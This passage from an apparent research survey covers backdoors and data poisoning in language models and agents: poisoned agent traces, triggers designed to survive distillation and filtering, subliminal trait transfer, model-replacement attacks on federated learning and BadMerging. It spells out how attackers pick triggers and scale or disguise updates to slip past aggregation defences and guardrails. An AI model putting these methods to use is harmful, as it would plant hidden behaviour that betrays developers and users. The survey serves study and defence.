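$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}^{\top} g_{\text{clean}}$$

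$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably follows the trigger with the payload. The weights are $\theta$ before the step and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradients of the backdoor loss and the loss on clean data are $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$. Clean examples contain no trigger, so training on them affects the backdoor only when the two gradients overlap. If their inner product is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor, while a positive inner product means the step strengthens it.

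The product was negative for all three models at the start, which is consistent with the drop that followed. Gradients change during training, though, so the approximation can't predict the result of thousands of steps. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and Zhan and colleagues do not explain why that stage preserved what remained.

### Poisoned records of agents at work

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways to exploit this. An attacker can supply poisoned traces, publish a model that already contains a backdoor, or hide instructions in a web page that a trace-collecting agent will visit. If that agent follows the hidden instructions, its trace will include the malicious action, and the developer will train a new agent on it. The attacker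 can do this without access to the dataset. Ordinary prompt injection affects an agent only while it reads the page, but this attack trains the behaviour into another agent's weights.

In the hidden-instruction experiments, 200 of the 4,000 traces were poisoned for agents that use customer-service tools, and 1,242 of the 54,000 for agents that browse the web. Boisvert and colleagues report that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Zhan and colleagues recount that, in the same study, reinforcement learning improved the agents' ordinary work but barely changed the attack success rate.

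Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, needed much more poisoned data. The team, from Microsoft and Northeastern University, fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean traces of long coding tasks, plus poisoned traces in which the trigger arrived in a tool's output. They then tested the agents on unfamiliar software projects. In tests with one payload, the attack never succeeded on these projects with 240 poisoned traces. Across three payloads, average success rates were 33% to 63% with 600 poisoned traces and 84% to 95% with 1,200.

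Syros and colleagues paired every poisoned trace with a matching one without the trigger, to teach the model when to behave normally. The 1,200 poisoned traces made up a quarter of the training set. An outsider could hardly get such a large share into someone else's data, so the researchers assume the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. The fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, but 12 steps of reinforcement learning repaired much of the damage in the smaller model, and its attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

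*Kerkoporta* also offers some indirect support for the belief account. The poisoned traces included reasoning in which the model noted the trigger and decided to act on it. When Syros and colleagues removed that reasoning, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. The larger model still succeeded 60.9% of the time on tasks like those in training, so it had learned a response from the examples alone, but the response carried over to new projects only when the examples also stated the rule. Declarations in pretraining may have helped for a similar reason.

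### Whether larger models are easier to poison

| Study | Planted behaviour | When the researchers tested it | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | During pretraining | Similar number of documents needed at every size |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | One exact command | After three stages of post-training | Higher success in larger models |
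| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one company | After instruction tuning | Larger models kept less of the preference |
| Zhan and colleagues | Sending out credentials | After clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No clear trend |
| Syros and colleagues | Three harmful commands | After poisoned fine-tuning | No consistent difference |

The first two results are less contradictory than they look because the experiments scaled training data differently. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more data, while *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison for every model in its main runs. Those runs therefore show the effect of model size when the proportion of poison stays constant. Larger datasets might not dilute the poison's effect, even though larger models learn more from it.

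A few additional runs in the same study were closer to Souly and colleagues' design. Each dataset contained 50,000 declarations with the rare string, and the datasets grew with the model. Final success over 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These are single runs, but they fit neither a constant effect nor a steady rise. The finding that success grows with model size therefore depends on the averages of the main runs.

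Differences between the payloads may explain some of the disagreement. A model needs little ability to produce gibberish, but more to produce an exact command with the right web address in a chat format that the poison never used. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining such a rare association through post-training. A mild preference between two companies is a third kind of payload, and instruction tuning may affect it by changing how a model talks about companies in general.

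The choice of measure also affects how model sizes compare. With 250 documents, even the least affected model in the gibberish tests scored almost five times the threshold for success, and a threshold that low can hide differences between sizes. Counting any success in 32 attempts can exaggerate them, because it can turn a rate of 0.7% into 13.1%. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, the preference left after instruction tuning was too small to distinguish reliably from noise.

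The largest models in the three pretraining studies had 13 billion, 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. Commercial models are far larger, so none of these trends can be extended to them with much confidence.

### Provenance, permissions and checks on actions

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* proposes defences at two points but does not test them. Before training, developers can prefer sources they trust, give anonymous web text less weight and screen the corpus for poison. The researchers expect screening to be difficult. Declarations look like normal technical writing. A filter that removed 99% of the 500,000 documents would still leave 5,000, twice as many as in the 0.0005% run.

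Where a finished model comes from also matters. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can both cause coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The researchers consider it more practical to control what the agent does. An operator can run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and give it only the permissions its task requires (least privilege). Software can also check each command against a list of permitted ones, pass it to a classifier or ask a person to approve it before it runs. These measures work even if the operator doesn't know the trigger, which is useful when the trigger is a file path that the agent needs for its work.

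Checks on actions also have limits. The payload in this study is relatively easy to recognise because it always contacts the same address. A backdoor that inserted a small flaw into each program the agent edits would be much harder to catch, though the study didn't test whether poisoned pretraining data can plant one. Boisvert and colleagues found that four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or outputs for harm, failed to prevent the leaks. In their benchmarks, an action often looked harmful only in context. Sandboxes and narrow permissions don't depend on such judgements, but an agent used to install software needs network access and permission to run new code.

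Developers who test an agent before release should use the same surrounding software that users will have. Syros and colleagues trained a backdoor to work only when a tool specific to one coding program was available. The attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one when the tool was present. It never succeeded without the tool or in a different program, even when the trigger was there.

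## Hidden behaviour passed from a teacher model to its student

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs usually wants most of the teacher's skill at a lower running cost. The student may also inherit a backdoor from the teacher. Reading the outputs won't necessarily reveal the backdoor, because a competent attacker leaves the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. Whether the student inherits it depends mainly on which prompts the developer uses and how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on.

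Distillation has two common forms. The student can train on text that the teacher has written, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which anyone who downloads an open model can compute. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

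where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. Suppose a certain word raises the teacher's probability of refusing from one in a million to one in a thousand. A hundred sampled answers would probably contain no refusal, but with logit distillation the raised probability reaches the student in every example that has the word.

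### Rare triggers mostly disappear

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, took six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 that complied with harmful requests more often after a trigger. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The students complied with at most 5.7% of triggered requests, and the trigger never raised a student's compliance rate by more than three percentage points. Five of the teachers complied with less than 40% of triggered requests, so they had little of the behaviour to pass on. The sixth teacher is a better test because it complied with 93.3% of triggered requests, and its student still complied with only 2.0%.

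Words from these triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students were trained on very few of the teacher's responses to them. Attackers choose rare triggers to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident, but this also keeps the triggers out of distillation data.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) varied how many distillation prompts contained the trigger, a rare two-letter string that made their teacher models refuse ordinary requests. When none of the 3,000 prompts contained it, students in all three model families refused no more often after the trigger than after other two-letter strings. When 150 prompts ended with the trigger, the students refused 95% to 97% of requests that contained it.

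Much of the students' refusal behaviour came from the prompts rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones and human-written answers for the rest. The Llama and Gemma students still refused 87% to 93% of triggered requests, so ordinary data poisoning would have been enough for them. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, depended on the teacher. It refused about 10% of triggered requests without one, 62% after training on the teacher's text and 95% after logit distillation. The triggered answers were identical with and without the teacher's text, so the rise from 10% to 62% must come from the answers to untriggered prompts. They suggest that the teacher's style is easier for the student to learn than human writing, which may leave more capacity for the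 few poisoned examples.

### Triggers made of common words

An attacker who expects distillation can choose a different trigger. De Muri and colleagues used three words that are each common in instruction data but seldom appear together, and fine-tuned the teacher to misbehave only when all three were present. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the payload, but too little to show in its answers. The student learns this shift from thousands of examples.

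In one test, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama and the student a 3-billion-parameter one. The teacher complied with 99.0% of harmful requests that contained all three trigger words. After distillation on Alpaca, the student complied with 23.9% of them, compared with 1.9% of requests without the trigger. When the payload was answering in French, the attack succeeded on the student 62.8% of the time.

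To check the explanation, the researchers removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the words, then put them back a portion at a time. The backdoor grew stronger as they did so, and most of the effect came from instructions with just one of the words.

The attacker has to guess roughly which dataset the developer will use. The trigger chosen for the Alpaca dataset had a success rate of only 7.8% on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. When the researchers chose trigger words with three datasets in mind, the rate on ShareGPT rose to 59.9%. Such guesses are realistic because developers often use well-known public datasets.

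Some students lost their safety training in general instead of acquiring a backdoor that worked only with the trigger. A Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 45.3% without it. A developer who ran an ordinary safety test would notice the high compliance without the trigger.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats continues number sequences, and a student trains on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats.

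The explanation begins with the weights that teacher and student share. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, and suppose a small amount of training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$. On some input $x$, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student also starts at $\theta_0$, so, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out, it has the same Jacobian. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

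$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T^{\top}\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step that increased its preference for cats, the student's step also increases that preference, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs on $x$. A student with different starting weights has a different Jacobian, so the product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

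The theorem covers a single small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied many steps in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the weights the teacher had before training and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

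The student's gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for reading digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the two agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that the two gradients shared, accuracy at reading digits fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. At least in this small network, the student therefore learned to read digits because of a tiny but persistent overlap between the gradients.

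The theory fits language models less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect in three models when the student trained a LoRA adapter with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The effect did not appear when the student trained all its weights, or when it used plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes. The gradient argument gives the direction of a student's first step but can't predict whether the final effect will be large enough to see.

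### A backdoor in a list of numbers

A student that has learned a preference for cats shows it whenever someone asks. A backdoor is harder to pass on because the student has to learn both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it. Two studies from October 2026 tested whether number sequences can pass on a backdoor.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. The teacher then continued number sequences, and a student with the same base model learned the teacher's probabilities for digits and separators. The student replied in French to 23.5% of prompts containing a female name from the teacher's training data and to 0.0% of those containing a male name. The rate was 20.2% for female names outside that data, so the student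 had learned something about female names in general. The 23.5% figure is the average of three runs that varied widely, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted a refusal backdoor in Qwen and Gemma teachers and tried four triggers, including one made of common words. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Logit distillation raised the average to 20.5%. With the common-word trigger and ordinary instructions, one Gemma student refused 85.5%.

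| | Dubiński and colleagues | Mansurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | French after a female name | Refusal after a chosen trigger |
| Trained weights in the student | Small adapter | All |
| Numbers, with the teacher's probabilities | 23.5% from 90,000 sequences | 9.9% from 3,000 sequences |
| Numbers, as sampled text | 8.5% from 4.5 million sequences | 2.1% from 3,000 sequences |
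| Comparison rate | 0.0% with male names | 2.2% in the original models |

The studies agree that the teacher's probabilities can carry a backdoor. They disagree on whether sampled text can too, perhaps because they used different amounts of data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on sampled numbers, and it first answered a female name in French only after about 3.4 million examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 examples, so they would probably have missed an equally slow effect. However, the positive result on sampled text comes from only one run, and its rate of French answers had fallen from a peak of 17.0% two checkpoints earlier.

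The choice of which weights to train also matters. In the main French experiment, the researchers trained adapters only on the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. When they put adapters of the same rank on all layers, the student never exceeded 1.0%. They also kept only the half of the number sequences most characteristic of the teacher. An attacker who supplies the data could filter it this way, but a developer who collects answers from a teacher has no reason to.

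Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of benchmark questions passed more easily than the backdoor. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the students gained an average of 3.2 percentage points on GPQA from number sequences alone. The control weakens this evidence, because the smallest Qwen model gained 3.5 points from the benchmark-trained teacher but also gained 2.0 from a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The difference is three questions out of 198. The evidence is stronger on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, where the same model scored 56.3% after learning from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after learning from the control. Most of these results come from single runs.

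The researchers suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's probabilities almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes them little when the trigger is absent. This difference would also explain why the French backdoor needed so many sampled sequences. But the 3,000-example experiments can't show that sampled text never carries a backdoor.

### How much passes in different models

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured in June how a weakness in the teacher's safety training carries over. They suppressed refusals in two 7-billion-parameter teachers by altering their internal activations, with five strengths of suppression. Each teacher answered harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. The researchers then compared the rise in harmful compliance in student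 and teacher:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{altered teacher's rate} - \text{normal teacher's rate}}$$

A $\tau$ of 0 means that none of the change passed from teacher to student, and 1 means that all of it did. For Llama 2, $\tau$ was 0.07 when the teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, and it rose to 0.25 and then 0.32 as the teacher's rate passed 90%. For Qwen2.5, $\tau$ was 0.35 when the teacher complied with 59% of requests. It reached 0.61 at the strongest setting, where the teacher complied with 92% and the student with 60%.

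A developer therefore can't assume that a ratio measured in one model family will hold in another. Two models are too few to show what causes the difference, though König and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's safety training is more robust. The trait had no trigger, so these ratios probably overstate how much of a backdoor would pass through the same data.

### Defences

Developers can search the distillation prompts for possible triggers. This works against rare strings, as the tests with no triggered prompts showed, but it can't work against a trigger made of ordinary words that the data must include. Training on sampled text instead of probabilities also helps, though it gives the student less information to learn from. This protection is less reliable if the data contains triggered prompts, since the small Qwen student learned its backdoor largely from text.

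Filtering the teacher's answers is even harder. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had teachers write short answers to ordinary instructions while favouring a person, country or religion, then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to it. The filters they then tested caught at most 5.8% of the remaining poisoned examples, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack. One student, GPT-4.1, named Ronald Reagan in 80% of answers to questions about its favourites. The rate was still 64% after the best-informed filtering of the teacher's answers, and 60% after another model paraphrased them all. A version of the attack with a trigger also survived both defences.

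In those experiments, the proportion of poisoned examples mattered more than their number, unlike with the backdoors that need a nearly constant number of documents. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. An outsider who can slip in only a few examples would therefore achieve little. A compromised teacher is more dangerous because it writes every answer.

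In tests so far, the number-sequence effect is blocked when the student has a different base model from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found that a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters did not pass to a Nemotron student. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal in ordinary subliminal data.

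The attack in *Phantom Transfer* evidently works differently, since its effect survived paraphrasing and passed from Google's Gemma to models from several other developers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and topics during pretraining. For example, one answer that the filter did catch, from a teacher that favoured the United Kingdom, used the British term "bin liners" in a list of things people forget for a party. Common-word triggers can also pass between model families. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered in French on 68.6% of prompts containing the trigger. Using a different base model for the student therefore helps against one kind of transfer, but it doesn't make an untrusted teacher safe.

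An auditor who knows the trigger could still wrongly clear a student model by testing the trigger only in the middle of requests. Sumit and colleagues found that Gemma teachers trained on a trigger at the end of a request also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused 85% to 88% of requests with the trigger at the end, but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. The researchers recommend testing several positions and training a comparison student without the teacher.

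Most of these checks require some idea of what to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tried to find a trait without knowing it. They had one teacher generate $m$ datasets for different tasks and fine-tuned the same base model separately on each, which gave weight changes $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$. They reasoned that a trait should appear in all these changes to about the same degree, while the skills for each task should vary. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

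$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change and $S$ records how much the changes vary in each direction. In the simplest case this divides each direction's average by its variance. A skill with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 would score 1.25, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100.

The researchers tested the method on animal preferences in a Qwen model. Removing some or all of the estimated direction from the weights suppressed the preference, with little effect on the model's performance on ten tasks. Moving the weights far along that direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a tester could identify the trait.

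Egan and colleagues have not tried the method on backdoors. It always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait. Amplifying a backdoor without its trigger may produce no visible change in behaviour. Their procedure for choosing how much to remove also relies on a test that detects the trait, and for a backdoor that test would normally require the trigger. Triggers made of common words may also violate the assumption that the trait appears evenly across datasets. For example, one word in the trigger that De Muri and colleagues chose for Alpaca occurs 3,792 times in that dataset but seven times in their mathematics dataset.

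## One poisoned update averaged into a shared model

Distillation passes on a backdoor through a teacher model's outputs. Federated learning and model merging combine other people's weight changes directly, so an attacker who controls one contribution has to use it to change the combined model. A developer merges finished models once, while federated learning runs in rounds. In each round, a server sends the current model to participants, such as phones, and combines the updates they return.

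### Scaling an update to survive the average

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's rule as

$$G^{t+1} = G^{t} + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1} - G^{t}\big)$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s model after training. There are $n$ participants, the server picks $m$ of them for the round, and $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves.

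Suppose all ten participants take part and $\eta = 1$, so each update counts for a tenth. One weight in the shared model is 0.50, and the attacker's backdoor needs it to be 0.80. If the nine honest changes cancel out, submitting a change of +0.30 moves the weight only to 0.53, so the attacker must submit +3.0 to reach 0.80.

The same multiplication works for the whole model. To replace $G^t$ with a backdoored model $X$, the attacker submits approximately

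$$\tilde{L} = G^{t} + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G^{t})$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The attack assumes that the honest updates nearly cancel out, which is most accurate late in training, when they mainly reflect the quirks of each participant's data. Small departures from this assumption do little to weaken the attack. For example, if each honest participant had moved the weight by +0.02, the weight would have ended at 0.818.

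The attack was tested on two tasks. In the first, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green ones or ones with racing stripes, as birds. The second was word prediction for phone keyboards, with 83,293 Reddit users as participants, 100 of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The scaling factor was 100 in both tasks.

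A single attacker, selected for one round of training, immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without hurting the main task. Poisoning the training data without scaling up the resulting update did not have this effect. The backdoor faded as honest participants kept training, but even a weak one, which completed a common phrase with a rare last word, lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted near the end of training lasted much longer than those planted early, because honest updates are large early in training and overwrite them.

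An attacker who controls several participants is selected more often. In the word-prediction task, controlling eight of about 80,000 participants gave an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives two figures for how many participants ordinary data poisoning would need to match this, 400 and 2.5% (about 2,000), so scaling cut the number needed at least fiftyfold.

### Changing how the server adds

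A server can make large updates count for less. Suppose the nine honest changes to the weight run from −0.04 to +0.04 in steps of 0.01, and the attacker again submits +3.0.

| Server's rule | What it does with the ten changes | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds them and divides by ten | 0.30 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks any change above 0.1 to 0.1, then averages | 0.01 |
| Coordinate median | Takes the middle value, separately for each weight | 0.005 |
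| Krum | Keeps one update that lies close to many others and drops the rest | Between −0.01 and 0.01 |
| Added noise | Averages, then adds a random number | 0.30, give or take the noise |

In a real model, clipping and Krum look at the whole update and not at one weight. All four defences have known weaknesses.

**Norm clipping** limits an update's length to a bound $S$, so an attacker can scale only up to that bound:

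$$\gamma = \frac{S}{\lVert X - G^{t}\rVert}$$

A limit on update length weakens a backdoor less when the backdoor needs only a small change to the model. The backdoor phrase ending in "is delicious" required an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while the rare ending "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An attacker can also use more participants. In rounds of 1,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 50 could still make the attack work for some phrases, although five of the ten test phrases needed updates above the limit of 15. *FedBlock* (2024) describes a related method, projected gradient descent, which keeps the poisoned model close to the shared one throughout the attacker's training. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), an attacker can get an update past statistical checks by limiting its variance as well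 as its length.

**Added noise** does not remove the attacker's contribution, so servers combine it with clipping, usually to protect privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still measured 25% backdoor accuracy at a noise level of 0.1. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

The coordinate median is much harder to defeat with one huge update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues accept that it protects against model replacement, but they object that it reduced word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker present. Accuracy fell because the median ignores people whose data is unusual, and learning from them is one purpose of federated training. The median may not be fully secure either, since *Edge Intelligence* (2020) reports that an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues, which also enlarges the malicious update, remained effective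 against both the median and Krum. That attack was more limited, however, because according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues it changed the label of one image and required the attacker to take part in every round.

**Krum** adds up each update's distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n is now the number of updates in the round and $f$ is the number of attackers the server expects. It selects the update with the lowest total. This can help the attacker, because the selected update becomes the next shared model without averaging. Honest updates are widely scattered, so an attacker can submit unscaled models close to the current shared model, where they have the most neighbours. In a test with 1,000 participants, an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them had a high chance of having its model selected.

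Krum and the median also require the server to see individual updates. Many federated systems deliberately prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum, since an update can leak private training data. (Certified training takes another approach and proves that a limited number of bad participants can't change a given prediction.)

### Poison on honest machines

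These defences look for a participant that behaves differently from the others. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every participant follows the rules but some have unknowingly collected poisoned data, for instance from a public dataset.

If the poison adds 0.03 to the change from each of ten honest participants, both the average and the median rise by 0.03. Averaging dilutes the poison only when other participants' updates don't contain it. Clipping has little effect because no update is unusually large.

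Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, with ten participants who trained and shared LoRA adapters for 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string. With 10% of the training data poisoned and spread over all participants, the attack succeeded between 92.8% and 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The attack was much weaker when only some participants had poisoned data. At a poison rate of 10%, it succeeded less than 1% of the time with one affected participant and more than 60% of the time with four.

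The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which overstates its results. Krum and FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates) kept the attack's success rate close to zero when fewer than half of the participants were affected. All the tested defences failed when more than half were affected, which is a serious limit because a poisoned public dataset could easily reach most participants.

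A server that examined only late updates would also have trouble telling the affected participants from the clean ones. The backdoor's share of the combined update rose quickly, peaked, and then shrank, because a model that has learned the backdoor gets little further gradient from the poisoned examples.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) returned to deliberate attackers and looked for updates that are too similar. Attackers share a goal, so their updates point in more similar directions than those of honest participants, who have different data. The server links every pair of updates with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and describes each participant by its position in the resulting network. It then groups participants with similar positions, requires a group to contain more than half of all participants, and discards the outliers.

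FedGraph, a defence against poisoned updates, was tested on three 7-billion-parameter models with ten participants, up to four of them malicious. Five of the attacks aimed to make Llama 2 respond negatively after a trigger, and with plain averaging they succeeded 44% to 92% of the time. The existing defences FreqFed and FLAME hardly helped, while FedGraph reduced all five rates to zero. On average, FedGraph classified 95.5% of participants correctly, with a false-positive rate of 2.33%.

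The abstract also reports attack success rates below 10%, but the detailed results include 21% for one attack that made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests. Those tests are a poor measure of backdoors because, with plain averaging, Llama 2 complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 40% to 47% of those that didn't. So the poisoning had mostly weakened the model's safety training in general.

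FreqFed worked with a minority of affected participants in one of the two studies but failed with a minority of attackers in the other. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave all participants similar data, whereas Chen and colleagues gave them different mixtures. Clean updates are more alike when the data is alike, so poisoned ones are easier to pick out. FedGraph is designed for a minority of attackers, so it would probably keep the poisoned updates if most participants had the same poison.

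### Why a small coefficient weakens a backdoor

Merging uses almost the same sum. Each finished model $\theta_i$ started from the same base model $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, and the difference between them is its task vector, $\Delta\theta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta\theta_i$$

Task arithmetic, a common merging method, sets every coefficient $\lambda_i$ to 0.3, so a backdoored model contributes only 30% of its weight change, whereas a single downloaded adapter takes effect at full strength. The attacker can't easily compensate by scaling up the weight change, because the developer chooses the coefficient later and the published model has to perform well by itself to attract users.

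The effect on a backdoor depends on where the triggered input started. Let $s(\lambda)$ be the attacker's class score minus the correct class's score for a triggered image, so that the attack succeeds when $s$ is positive. Models with a common base often behave roughly linearly between two sets of weights, which gives

$$s(\lambda) \approx (1-\lambda)\,s(0) + \lambda\, s(1)$$

Suppose the lead is −4 when the attacker's model has weight 0 and +6 when it has weight 1. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the lead is −1, and the backdoor fails. If the lead at weight 0 were −2 instead, the lead at $\lambda = 0.3$ would be +0.4, and the backdoor would survive. An attacker who can find a trigger with a positive lead at both weight 0 and weight 1 does not need to know $\lambda$.

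Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *BadMerging*, the first attack designed for model merging. They first optimised a small image patch to push the public base model towards the attacker's class, then fine-tuned their own model to respond to the same patch. Because the path between the two models is not perfectly straight, they also trained on random mixtures of the models' internal features.

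The researchers merged six image classifiers, one of which had a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 1% of the picture. The table gives results for an attack on the task the backdoored model was trained to do.

| Attack | Success before merging | Success after merging |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 4.99% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.88% |
| BadMerging, optimised patch only | 0.45% | 18.2% |
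| BadMerging, mixture training only | 100% | 21.76% |
| BadMerging, both parts | 100% | 98.14% |

The merge that included a backdoored model averaged 76.39% accuracy on clean images, compared with 76.51% for a merge of clean models. The attack's success rate fell from 100% with two models in the merge to 92.52% with eight. The attacker could also target a task that someone else had contributed. A backdoored model trained on everyday objects made the merged model classify other road signs as stop signs 99.06% of the time.

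Ordinary backdoors sometimes survive merging. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged four clean models with two backdoored using an older attack, TrojViT. Even with the best merging method they tried, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two affected tasks, and it spread to tasks whose own models were clean. Two backdoored models contribute more to the merged model than one does, which may partly explain the difference from BadNets, though the attacks also differ.

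### Adding and subtracting backdoors

Subtraction might remove a backdoor that merging has added. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model trained on the same task. Adding more of this vector to a clean model raised the attack success rate sharply but hardly changed accuracy.

They tested a harder case for the attacker by merging one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. On CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, BadNets succeeded 0.2% of the time and BadMerging 27.3%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs, BadMerging succeeded 84.0% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 90% in their own single-task merges, so the success rate evidently depends on details of the setup.

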